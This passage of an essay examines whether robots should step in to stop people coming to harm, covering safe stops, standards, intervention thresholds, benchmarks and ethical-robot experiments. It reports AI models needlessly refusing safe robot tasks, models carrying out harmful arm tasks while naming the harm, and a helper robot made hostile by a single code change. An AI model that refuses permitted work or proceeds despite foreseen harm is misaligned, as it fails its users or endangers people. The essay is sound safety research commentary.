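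Agility Robotics, which makes the kneeling humanoid Digit 5, ran into this problem with an earlier model. The company had added a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot fell when communication between the two failed, according to its *Built for the Real World*. It then moved the controller on board and added a controlled stop. The motors stay powered until the robot can come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The company still kept its robots behind barriers.

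Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. When a person comes near, it can kneel, stop or move out of the way, as Tangermann reports. Kneeling is a good safe state for a humanoid on its own, because a kneeling robot is stable and has less far to fall. But humanoids with legs are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

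A rescue robot could not use the same rule, because it might kneel in the middle of the road with a child in its arms. Once a robot has hold of someone, the right thing to do when it fails depends on why it is holding them:

| What the robot is doing when it fails | If it lets go | If it freezes | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing the weight of a man who fell | He drops | He hangs from its arms until help comes | Lower him slowly to the floor |
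| Holding a woman back from her front door | She may go out | It traps her in its grip | Let go and call someone |
| Gripping a child's arm at the kerb | The child may run into the road | The child is safe for the moment | Hold on until the cars have passed, then let go |
| Leaning on someone's chest | The person can breathe | The person may suffocate | Get off at once |

Whether a robot's hands should open or lock when the power fails therefore depends on the kind of hold, and the robot has to identify the hold at a moment when its computer may have crashed. One answer is a small, separate safety computer that continuously records whether the robot is bearing someone's weight.

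E-BAR solves part of the problem mechanically. A load can't push the actuator that raises its arms backwards, so the arms lock in place and a power cut shouldn't drop the person. Someone who can stand could then walk out through the open front of the frame, but someone who can't would be stuck. Lowering a person gently takes no power in principle, because gravity moves them down and a brake or damper can slow the descent. This is much easier on a heavy wheeled base than on two legs, which need power to stay upright while the person's weight shifts.

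Strength is another obstacle. Claims Journal puts Digit 5's maximum load at about 50 pounds (23 kg), which is just enough for the 20 kg child, and only if the child keeps still.

### Standards for robots that can fall over

ISO is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for machines with this problem. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, open to comment from national standards bodies. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is due around mid-2028.

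The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots whose movements an operator controls entirely by remote, which is how many early rescue robots would probably work. A humanoid that catches people at home would instead come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. The current edition dates from 2014, when a legged household robot was not a realistic product. ISO registered the final draft of a new edition for approval in July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026. The new edition takes account of physical contact between people and service robots but excludes medical uses, so a robot that restrains patients in a hospital might need to meet different rules from one that restrains someone in a flat.

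Research has also concentrated on matters other than robots pushing, catching or holding people. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer looked at standards, which lag behind the technology. Agility, which sells to factories, says it will need much stronger evidence of safety before its robots can work among the public or in homes. It is right, though this view also suits its business. A robot that catches people has to be tested on people who fall, while one that only has to keep away from people can be shown to be safe by never touching them.

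## Can a robot tell in time that it should step in?

A robot that could catch people without hurting them would still have to judge whether harm is coming, when it will be too late to prevent it, and whether the robot's own action would help. It can get some of these right and still fail. It may predict that a toddler is going to pull a pan off the stove, but only once her hand is on the handle. Or it may predict this in time, but knock the pan over itself when it lunges at her.

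### A threshold for stepping in

All three judgments fit into one rule. Let *p* be the probability that harm is coming and *H* its severity. Let *e* be the share of that harm the robot would avert, and *C* the cost of intervening, including any injury, fright or loss of freedom. The robot should step in when

$$p\,e\,H>C,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{C}{eH}$$

In the earlier example of the child and the car, the dive was a tenth as bad as the collision and always worked, so *e* was 1 and the threshold was 10%. If the dive averts only half the harm on average, the threshold doubles to 20%. If it averts only a tenth, the robot should not dive even if it is sure the car will hit the child.

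The rule applies only where the robot may use force, so it doesn't allow a robot to hold the man on the stepladder.

Every term except *H* changes as the accident gets closer. The evidence improves, so *p* moves toward 0 or 1. Meanwhile *e* shrinks, and it reaches zero at the last moment when anyone could still help. *C* grows, because the force needed to move a person rises steeply as the time runs out. Take the adult in the path of a reversing lorry, and set the severity of being hit at 100 (the costs and shares averted are invented):

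| Time left | What the robot does | *C* | *e* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s | Steers the person away with a hand on the back | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.8 s | Pushes the person, who probably falls | 10 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.4 s | Throws the person clear | 30 | 0.6 | 50% |

A robot that acts early therefore needs much less certainty than one that acts late. Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence improves faster than the required certainty rises.

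### A good detector and a rare danger

Suppose a household robot comes across 1,000 situations a day in which someone could conceivably get hurt, such as a person on the stairs or a child near the corner of a table. Serious harm is really coming in one out of every 100,000. The robot detects 95% of the real dangers and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of the harmless situations. (These figures are invented too, and the detector is a very good one.)

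A real danger then turns up about once every 100 days, while the robot raises about one false alarm a day. The probability that any given alarm is real is

$$p=\frac{0.95\times 0.00001}{0.95\times 0.00001+0.001\times 0.99999}\approx 0.0094$$

or about one in 106. If the robot grabbed somebody at every alarm, it would grab about 105 people who were in no danger for each one who was. That is roughly the error rate that raised the cost of the pond rescues to $200 per owner. By the table above, an alarm this weak does not quite justify even a hand on the back.

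A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because catching every real danger would raise *p* only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but for *p* to reach 10%, the robot could raise a false alarm in no more than about one in 12,000 harmless situations.

Robots do so many things in a day that even a low error rate produces regular mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes. Most of those would presumably be harmless, like dropping a spoon, but mistakenly deciding to grab someone would not be.

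### How well do current models see harm coming?

Real false alarm rates are much higher than 0.1%, at least on the road. In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) showed six AI models five-second stretches of real footage, mostly from dashcams, and asked whether to issue a warning now. On footage without a hazard, the models warned 4% to 16% of the time. At those rates, a robot that met 1,000 harmless situations a day would raise 40 to 160 false alarms.

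People did no better by this measure. Three human raters watched some of the same footage and warned on 13% of the harmless stretches. But they were deciding whether to warn, and they would surely have wanted better evidence before physically intervening. Traffic is also more dangerous than a living room, so warning without a specific hazard is more reasonable there.

The raters were better than the models at noticing real accidents. Half a second before the impact, when a robot could do very little, the raters warned in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 66% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 19% for the weakest model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL.

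Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite problem. One second before the hazard's marked start in the datasets, it was already warning on 57% of the clips, compared with 25% for people. Some of those early warnings may have been justified, since the human raters also often saw trouble before the marked start. To find out what the models were reacting to, Vasileva used a video editor to erase the road user involved in the accident. Of 81 clips where the erasure worked, Opus 5.5 still warned on 25 just before the moment of impact. A human observer who had not seen the originals warned on six, mostly because the camera car still swerved to avoid something no longer there.

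Opus 5.5 seems to react partly to the general look of a busy road. A household robot with the same tendency would react to the look of a kitchen, where there are knives and steam most evenings and usually nobody gets hurt.

### When is it too late?

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (September 2025) released ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety tests from Google DeepMind that covers the second judgment. They used AI to turn injury reports from American emergency departments into realistic videos of five to ten seconds. Of the 287 videos in the final set, 94 show situations where someone could realistically get injured, and the other 193 show potentially confusing cases without such an injury.

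Five people rated each video and identified, among other things, the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have intervened to prevent the injury. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average, and within half a second in 56% of the videos.

That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but an error of 0.75 seconds is nearly as long as the 0.8 seconds the robot had to push the adult out of the lorry's way. It is better to err early, because a robot that puts the last moment to intervene too early acts on weaker evidence than it could have had, while one that puts it too late doesn't prevent the injury. Jindal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates tended to be earlier than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.

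The test is easier than the real task because it covers clips that have already ended, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to predict the last moment before it arrives. The test also leaves out the most ambiguous accidents, because Jindal and colleagues kept only the videos on which the raters roughly agreed about the timing, with a standard deviation below one second.

The last moment at which a robot can prevent a given accident also depends on the robot. Suppose a robot stands two metres from the toddler at the stove, moves at 1.5 metres per second and needs 0.4 seconds to close its arms around her. It has to set off about 1.7 seconds before the pan tips. If its computer takes another three seconds to recognise the danger, the signs of danger have to be visible almost five seconds before the pan tips, when she may still be looking at something else.

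A three-second delay is realistic. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, built a monitor from a small model that runs continuously and a larger one that handles unclear cases. It took 3.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.25 for a single large model. Smaller models are faster, but on ASIMOV-2.0 they were generally worse at judging danger. Faster chips will presumably shorten these delays, but not the time a robot needs to cross the room.

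Pu and colleagues tested models on 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household robots doing something unsafe. They marked the point of no return in each video and set the deadline for intervening 200 milliseconds before it. An alarm was timely if it came between the first visible sign of danger and the deadline, and no model managed this in more than 22% of the videos. GPT-5.1 raised the alarm too early in 38% and missed the danger in 29%, and Claude Opus 4.1 was too early in 67%. Both models are from 2025, so current ones may well do better. But the deadline was also generous because the danger came from the robot itself, which might be able to stop its own arm in 200 milliseconds but couldn't reach a child across the kitchen in that time.

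Google DeepMind has since released several models for robots. The April 2026 version belongs to a line that was 10% better at spotting hazards in video than Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model, according to Rocking Robots' *Google DeepMind launches Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 with improved spatial reasoning*. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the July version finds key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. They give no score for finding the last moment to prevent an injury, which is a different task, so their results don't show whether the 0.75-second figure has improved.

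Google DeepMind does not recommend relying on these models in an emergency. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* includes an example in which a model watches a clip of a child near an electrical outlet and puts the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds. But the same page warns that even the robots' ability to stop work when a person comes near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the July version, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, including any where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which would clearly include deciding whether to grab a child.

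### Would the robot's act help?

Models find it harder to predict what an action will do than to recognise a danger. ASIMOV-2.0 also includes 319 written scenarios, each with an action that a robot might take. On average, the three leading models of the time identified the most likely type of injury in 92.3% of cases. They did worse at judging whether the action would eliminate the risk, reduce it, increase it or make no difference. The top score was 74%, so even the best model misjudged about one action in four, though always answering "no difference" would have scored only 38%. The top score for predicting how bad the likely injury would be after the action was 66%.

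These were also written descriptions, but a robot has to work from video. All the model families were worse at recognising risks in video than in text. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Jindal and colleagues illustrate the test with a spoken warning. In their example, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot is to tell her at once, pointing at the boy. This is an excellent response, because she can get the pill out more safely than a robot can, and if it turns out to be a sweet, the warning has done no harm. A robot that put its own finger in his mouth might push the pill down his throat. To judge the effects of doing that, the robot would have to predict how the boy would react and how accurately its own hand would move, which is much harder than predicting the effect of a sentence.

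### Six ways to respond

A more recent benchmark covers the choice between responses. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, gave models 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. In each, a robot has an instruction to carry out and must choose one of these responses (the last two only come up in the sequences):

| Response | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands |
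| Refuse | The aim of the task is harmful |
| Clarify | The robot needs to ask for missing information |
| Constrain | The task is fine if the robot takes certain precautions |
| Recover | Something has gone wrong, but the robot can safely put it right |
| Escalate | Only a human can deal with it safely |

To get full marks, a model had to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences.

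GPT-6 Astra did not always plan well for dangers it recognized. In the sequences that called for precautions, it proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and understood the risk. The ASIMOV-2.0 scores show the same weakness.

The leading models made far more mistakes on the side of caution. "Needless caution" here means doing anything other than proceeding with a safe task, and "missed danger" means proceeding when the robot should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called a human:

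| Model | Needless caution, images | Missed danger, images | Needless caution, sequences | Missed danger, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 4.6% | 42.1% | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 6.5% | 26.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.9% | 64.7% | 47.4% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 17.4% | 7.0% | 71.9% | 0.0% |

Cui and colleagues used safety examples to train a version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model of the kind that could run on a robot's own computer. The trained version missed no dangers in the sequences, but it held back on 71.9% of the safe tasks.

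About three quarters of the single-image tasks involve a danger, so when Claude Opus 5.5 held back, it was right about 86% of the time. In a home where only one task in 100,000 involved a danger, a robot with the same error rates would be right about once in every 50,000 times it held back. Ordinary life is probably easier to judge than Cui and colleagues' safe tasks, but it would have to be enormously easier for the robot to be a useful rescuer.

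*EmbodiSafety* tests dangers that arise from the robot's own task, such as handing someone a knife blade first, rather than whether a robot should touch people to protect them. Its images are AI-generated. All the responses are at the mild end of the scale, where the worst result of needless caution is an annoying question or an unfinished job. A model that is wrong this often about carrying a knife is not ready to decide when to physically restrain someone. Google DeepMind's (2026) similar test, ASIMOV-Agentic, partly measures whether a model asks for human help when it is uncertain.

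### Robots with something else to do

The models in Vasileva's study only had to look for danger. A bystander robot is also doing another task, such as fetching milk or stacking crates, and there is some evidence that having another task makes models overlook dangers they would otherwise recognise.

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes 15 trials in which an AI model controlled a cheap robot arm. The tasks involved hazards such as a knife, or chocolate where a cat could get it. When asked about the situation separately, the model named the harm every time. But when controlling the arm, it attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials. It completed the task in four, and failed in the others only because the arm was clumsy. The model mentioned the harm in three of its 464 steps, and each time it went on with the task immediately afterward.

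That experiment had only fifteen trials with one arm, but *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) found much the same in 91 simulated household scenes. Most of the AI agents recognised the risk when asked, but few refused to act. In about half of the episodes that ended in harm, the agent never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim. The agents were creating these dangers themselves. A robot would presumably overlook someone falling across the room even more easily.

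The obvious remedy is a separate monitor that only checks whether anyone is in danger, but running that check thousands of times a day brings back the problem of false alarms. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three models as monitors in three robot case studies, varying how much recent history each received. The models could warn before unsafe events, but the best set-up depended on the safety objective. A designer who mainly wants to avoid missed interventions would choose a different monitor from one more worried about false interventions. A written rule, such as a robot constitution, could specify which error is worse, but it can't make the monitor more accurate.

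### Speaking first

A milder response does less harm when it is mistaken, so the robot can act on weaker evidence. Suppose being hit by the lorry counts as 100 units of harm, a needless warning counts as 0.2, and a real warning averts half the harm on average because people heed it half the time. A warning is then justified when the chance of real danger exceeds 0.4%. The household robot's alarms are real 0.94% of the time, which is enough to justify a shout but far too low to justify a push.

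Speaking also gives the robot better evidence. If it says "That pan is about to fall" and the father answers that he has hold of it, *p* drops to almost zero. If nobody reacts and the toddler keeps pulling, *p* rises. Meanwhile, the robot can move closer and hold out an arm, which hardly bothers anyone and gives it a better chance of catching the pan.

However, warnings lose their effect when they are repeated. A robot that gives one false warning a day will have given about a hundred before the first real one, and by then the family may have stopped listening. A robot should warn quietly about small risks and stop mentioning those that people have told it they know about.

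Shouting a warning takes about a second, and the person may need perhaps another second to react. A robot with less than two seconds has to choose between using force and doing nothing useful. A child running into the road may leave it one second. A fall leaves even less, with only about a quarter of a second of reliable warning in the research behind MIT's E-BAR. Cars that brake automatically work under similar time pressure, and they sometimes brake when there is no danger.

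In these cases the designer has to set the threshold beforehand, and where the robot works matters a great deal. Suppose the same detector, with its 95% detection and 0.1% false alarms, is used at a busy school crossing where one situation in 1,000 is a real danger. Nearly half of its alarms are real, compared with one in 106 in the living room. According to the lorry table, that is more than enough to justify a hard push, but not quite enough to justify throwing someone clear.

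This is a good practical reason to expect more from protective robots than from bystander robots. A robot assigned to a crossing or a swimming pool sees real dangers more often, and its maker can tune it to the few kinds that occur there. A milk robot crossing the park should mostly just speak up and call for help, unless the harm has visibly begun. A child lying face down in a pond is very unlikely to be a false alarm, so the robot doesn't need to be unusually good at prediction, but it does need a way to get her out.

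## How have engineers written the clause into robots, or left it out?

In 2014, engineers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tested a small wheeled robot with a version of the inaction clause in its code. They told the robot where the danger was, so it did not have to recognise it. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains the idea with the example of a person walking toward a hole in the ground. A nearby robot can keep itself safe by standing still or turning away. But if it can predict her path as well as its own, it can also get in her way, because bumping into the robot would harm her less than falling.

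### A robot that gets in the way

The roboticist Alan Winfield developed the robot with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu. It carried a simulator of itself, its surroundings and anyone else nearby, which they called a consequence engine. The engine ran in a loop:

1. List the moves the robot could make next.
2. Simulate each move to predict what would happen to the robot and to the person.
3. Score both outcomes from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous).
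4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, pick any move that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, pick the move that is least dangerous for the person.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, give these scores for the example of the hole:

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
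| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The robot goes ahead and right, because 4 is the lowest score in the person's column. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, also describes this as the move with the lowest combined score. The two rules pick the same move here, but they would not always. If the robot could stop her only by bumping her aside and falling into the hole itself, the combined score would be 14, against 10 for standing still. A robot that minimized the combined score would therefore let her fall, while one that minimized only her score would save her, as Asimov's First Law requires.

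In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the person and a marked area for the hole. In the first trial, the robot was alone and steered around the hole to reach its goal. In the second, the stand-in headed straight for the hole, which it could not detect. In every run, the robot left its route and moved into the stand-in's path, and the stand-in's own collision avoidance turned it away from the hole. The robot then continued to its goal.

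The second trial shows that a fairly simple program can carry out the inaction clause when the danger is known and the person is predictable. The rescue was also mild, since the robot only blocked the way and relied on the stand-in to turn aside. A real pedestrian might step around the robot and into the hole.

The rule is as literal as Asimov's. Any difference in the person's safety triggers it, so a robot would have to abandon its errand if it could reduce someone's danger from 1 to 0. The rule also doesn't include a check for whether the person knows about the danger, so the robot would block the man on the stepladder just as it blocked the stand-in.

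### Two people and one robot

The third trial added a second stand-in, also heading for the hole, and the team arranged for the robot to detect both at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

In each of the 14 failed runs, the robot had time to save at least one of the two stand-ins. Winfield saw in the videos that the robot set off toward one, detected the other and changed course, which he calls dithering. The consequence engine repeated its loop every half second and kept no record of its earlier decisions, so it could reverse them at any time. A robot that moves in the wrong direction for half a second loses about a second, because it has to come back. If it needs three seconds to reach either stand-in and has four, a single false start uses up all its spare time.

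The obvious remedy is to make the robot remember its first decision and stick to it. Winfield and colleagues call this "just as bad", which seems too harsh. Sticking to the first decision would probably have saved one stand-in in most of the failed runs, and it would not have prevented the three double rescues if the robot had been free to choose again once the first stand-in was safe. But a robot that could never switch would keep heading for a man who had already stopped at the edge, even while a child behind him walked in.

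A better rule would be to stay with one person until that person is safe or beyond help, and to switch earlier only if someone else is in much greater danger. The designer then has to decide how much greater the danger must be, and if the margin is too small, the robot will dither again.

A robot that commits to one rescue still has to choose whom to save. Winfield deliberately left out a rule for that choice, partly because he thought ethicists should decide it rather than engineers. But when two people are in equal danger, saving either one is better than saving nobody. A reader of his blog pointed out that Asimov had already solved this in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot breaks an exact tie at random and then sticks to the result.

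### Changing one line of code

In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) moved the prediction and scoring into a separate program, the Ethical Layer, which supervises a robot's ordinary controller. The layer can forbid an action that the controller proposes. It can also generate an action and make the robot carry it out, an ability that any rescue requires. In a factory, for example, it might always consider stopping a worker who is approaching dangerous equipment. If none of its options is good enough, it can look for more, such as warning someone before opening a door that would hit them. The 2014 robot couldn't give warnings, because it could only drive around.

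In four experiments, the layer let one humanoid robot keep another, which stood in for a human, from harm. But in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) also showed how easily someone could turn such a robot against the person it was helping.

They used two 60 cm humanoids and a floor with two "buttons", one right and one wrong. The helper knew which was which, while the stand-in simply walked toward one of them. About once a second, the helper predicted what would happen if it did nothing, went to either button itself, or pointed at either one. It then scored where each robot would end up:

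$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

Here *d* is the robot's final distance from the wrong button. The score is close to 0 at the wrong button and close to 1 a metre away. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code, which set whose score the helper tried to maximise:

| Version | What it maximised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The stand-in's score | Pointed to the right button if the stand-in was heading for the wrong one |
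| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right button itself, ignoring the stand-in |
| Aggressive | Minus the stand-in's score | Pointed to the wrong button if the stand-in was heading for the right one |

The layer intervened only if its best and worst options differed by more than 0.2. This improves on the 2014 rule because the robot no longer has to act on trivial differences.

Someone who can rewrite a machine's code could make almost any machine hostile, for example by aiming a self-driving van at pedestrians. But a rescue robot has further abilities that are useful to an attacker, because it can predict where a person is going, get there first and hold on. It could use the methods that keep a woman away from a hole to keep her from reaching an exit. Companies that build in the inaction clause therefore have a particularly strong reason to protect the scoring code and to make the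 robot no stronger than its rescues require.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed. They doubt that this would stop determined hackers or unscrupulous designers, and conclude that such robots need legislation. Their architecture paper also lists the option of different ethical settings for different users as an advantage. That may be convenient, but an abusive user could change any setting that users are allowed to change.

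### Rules that a computer can check

A separate layer is easier to test than rules scattered through a robot's software. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). In model checking, a computer goes through every situation that a model of a program can reach and looks for any in which the program breaks a stated requirement. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used it on an agent that ranks its plans by an explicit ethical policy. The computer could prove that the agent always chose the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

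Suppose a milk robot's policy ranks four principles in this order: do not injure anyone, do not let anyone come to harm, do not damage property, and finish the errand. At the pond, walking past breaks the second principle and wading in breaks only the last two, so the robot wades in. But the same ranking would stop Asimov's Robbie from snatching Gloria out of the tractor's path, because that would knock the wind out of her, and a strict ranking with injury at the top forbids the robot to cause even a slight bruise to prevent a death.

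Ranking the principles by severity as well would solve this:

1. Do not cause serious injury.
2. Do not allow serious injury.
3. Do not cause minor injury.
4. Do not allow minor injury.

Robbie may now grab Gloria, but may not throw a bystander under the tractor to stop it. When the injuries are about equally bad, the ban on injury still takes priority over the inaction clause. The order also needs a rule about how likely the injury must be, and another to protect people who have chosen to take a risk.

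A proof of this kind covers what the robot chooses to do given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. If the robot mistakes two film students' rehearsal for a knife attack, it may tackle one of them and still comply with its verified policy.

### Keeping people's options open

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, tried to avoid defining harm at all. Their robot would preserve people's *empowerment*, which means how much they can influence what happens to them next:

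$$E=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here *A* is what a person does over the next few steps, and *S* is what that person can then perceive. *I* is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how strongly one depends on the other. The formula uses the way of acting that makes *I* largest. If each action has only one possible outcome, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person can bring about.

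This puts injury and loss of freedom on the same scale. To take invented figures, suppose an old woman can bring about 16 situations in the next few minutes, or 4 bits. If the robot locks the front door, she can bring about only 8, or 3 bits. If she goes out, falls and breaks her hip, she can bring about only 2, or 1 bit. She is certain to lose one bit if the door is locked, while if it is left open she loses, on average, three bits times her chance of falling. The robot should therefore leave the door open unless that chance is more than one in three. The same calculation counts against the padded bedroom that would prevent nearly all of an old man's falls.

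Salge and Polani's robot would also preserve its own empowerment and people's influence over the robot. Preserving that influence gives it a reason to let go when someone tells it to, which the First Law does not.

However, options are a poor substitute for what people care about. A painful burn that heals in a week may leave someone with almost as many options as before, and a robot might count a man sitting in an armchair as harmed because he could do more standing up. The calculation is also slow. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, the robot has a million sequences to consider, and a toddler could touch a hot stove before it finishes.

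### Looking after one's own mess

The computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked on the inaction clause twenty years before the Bristol experiments, and mostly decided against it. *The First Law of Robotics* is mainly about software agents that carry out orders on a computer, but one example involves a physical robot that fills a pothole as told and leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

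They proposed two kinds of constraint. An agent must never violate a "dont-disturb" constraint, even if someone orders it to. A "restore" constraint only requires it to clean up afterward, and orders take priority. The definition of the stricter kind is:

$$\text{if } W_0\models C\theta,\ \text{ then } W_j\models C\theta \text{ for every } j$$

$W_0$ is the world when the agent receives its order, $W_j$ is the world after its *j*th action, and $C\theta$ is a condition applied to a particular thing or person, such as "this child is out of the water". The constraint expresses a negative duty in logical notation, since the agent must not make the condition false if it holds at the start. It requires nothing if the child is already in the water, so a milk robot that obeyed it could walk past the child in the pond.

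The inaction clause would have no role in their basic model anyway. The model treats the agent as the only cause of change, so nobody gets into danger unless the agent puts them there.

Weld and Etzioni asked when an agent should prevent people from harming themselves, and called an agent that does this "vigilant". They noted that computers already had a primitive form of vigilance, such as requiring users to confirm that they want to delete all their files. To extend this, they suggested specifying whether each constraint covers the actions of the agent itself, a particular person, or everyone. An agent with a constraint on a particular person's actions would try to stop that person from breaking it.

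They then gave three reasons this would be a problem. The agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, so it might tidy away things he is still using. Users would probably find vigilance "extremely annoying". And an agent with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking whether anyone anywhere was about to do something dangerous.

They worked out how to write down a duty of vigilance, but not when an agent should have one. Their objections still hold. Draper and Sorell's focus groups disliked pushy robots, and a household robot that looks for danger all day will produce far more false alarms than real ones. But a confirmation message before deleting all the files is a good model for mild responses, because it takes the user only a second and still lets them go ahead.

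### Duties for people instead of robots

In *Beyond Asimov*, Robin Murphy and David Woods (2009) replaced Asimov's three laws with three that put most of the responsibility on people. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people in ways that suit their roles. The third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly and obeys the other two laws.

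The inaction clause is gone, but the first law could still create a duty to rescue. If professional standards required a lifeguard robot to pull swimmers out, a pool could not deploy one that didn't. The standards for a milk robot might require only a camera and a phone connection. This fits the view that the duty belongs to makers and owners. Whether a robot must be able to rescue someone would then depend on the standards, and those for humanoids are unfinished.

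The requirement for a smooth handover also matters in rescues. If a remote operator takes control while a robot is holding someone's weight, the robot should not relax its arms during the switch.

Google DeepMind cut the clause. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ran 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months and recorded 77,000 attempts at tasks. A language model proposed tasks for each robot, such as picking up a sponge, and a further check rejected proposals that broke a list of written rules called a "robot constitution". The first rule is only that a robot may not injure a human being.

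Ahn and colleagues explain that they deleted the ban on inaction because the robots had limited agency and "we do not want to bias towards in-action". AutoRT's constitution only guided and filtered task proposals, so a rule against letting people come to harm would hardly have led a robot to rescue anyone. It might well have led the model to reject more tasks in case somebody got hurt, even though a ban on inaction would be expected to make a robot more active.

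They also moved the robot's self-protection above obedience, because people might ask for tasks that would damage it. Another rule excluded all tasks involving humans or animals. In the examples that showed the model how to apply the rules, "Pick person" is rejected as harmful, so a robot that followed these rules would not pull a child out of a pond.

Leaving out the clause was sensible for these robots. Each had one arm and was not to lift anything heavier than a book. A person had to keep every robot in sight unless its workspace was fenced off, and a robot paused if the force on its joints got too high. The same rules would be much harder to defend for a strong humanoid alone in a house with a toddler.

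### Constitutions written by AI

A year later, Google DeepMind had AI models write the rules (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). The team started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. An image model added something risky to each, such as a chainsaw or a small child beside the robot, and a language model wrote rules to prevent the likely accidents. The team merged thousands of these rules into constitutions of various lengths. They generated other constitutions from what a language model had learned in training about 824 works of science fiction.

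Several of the generated rules bring back something like the inaction clause, while others pull the opposite way. Here is what some of them would suggest if a toddler were pulling a pan off the stove:

| Rule, in brief | Constitution | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce hazards, even if this interrupts other tasks | 32 rules, from images | Drop the errand and act |
| Do not ignore problems unrelated to the current task | 64 rules, from images | Act |
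| Get consent before performing any action | 64 rules, from images | Ask the toddler, or find a parent |
| Do not put observation before intervention when someone is at risk | 128 rules, from science fiction | Act |
| Explore all options before drastic measures | 128 rules, from science fiction | Speak first and grab last |
| Ask for a safety protocol before any dangerous action, or avoid acting | 64 rules, from science fiction | Wait |

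The 64 rules from images require the robot both to deal with the pan and to get consent first. A sensible model would presumably ignore the consent rule for a toddler, but then the outcome depends more on the model's judgment than on the rules. Sermanet and colleagues accept that rules can conflict and that a constitution needs to be combined with common sense. In one live test, their system refused to let someone cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile.

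To score the constitutions, they gave a model a situation and an instruction, and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. The score is how often its answer matched people's judgment of whether the instruction was undesirable. They also ran an "adversary" test, in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. Guessing would score about 50%. These are some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

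| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Do what a good person would do", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
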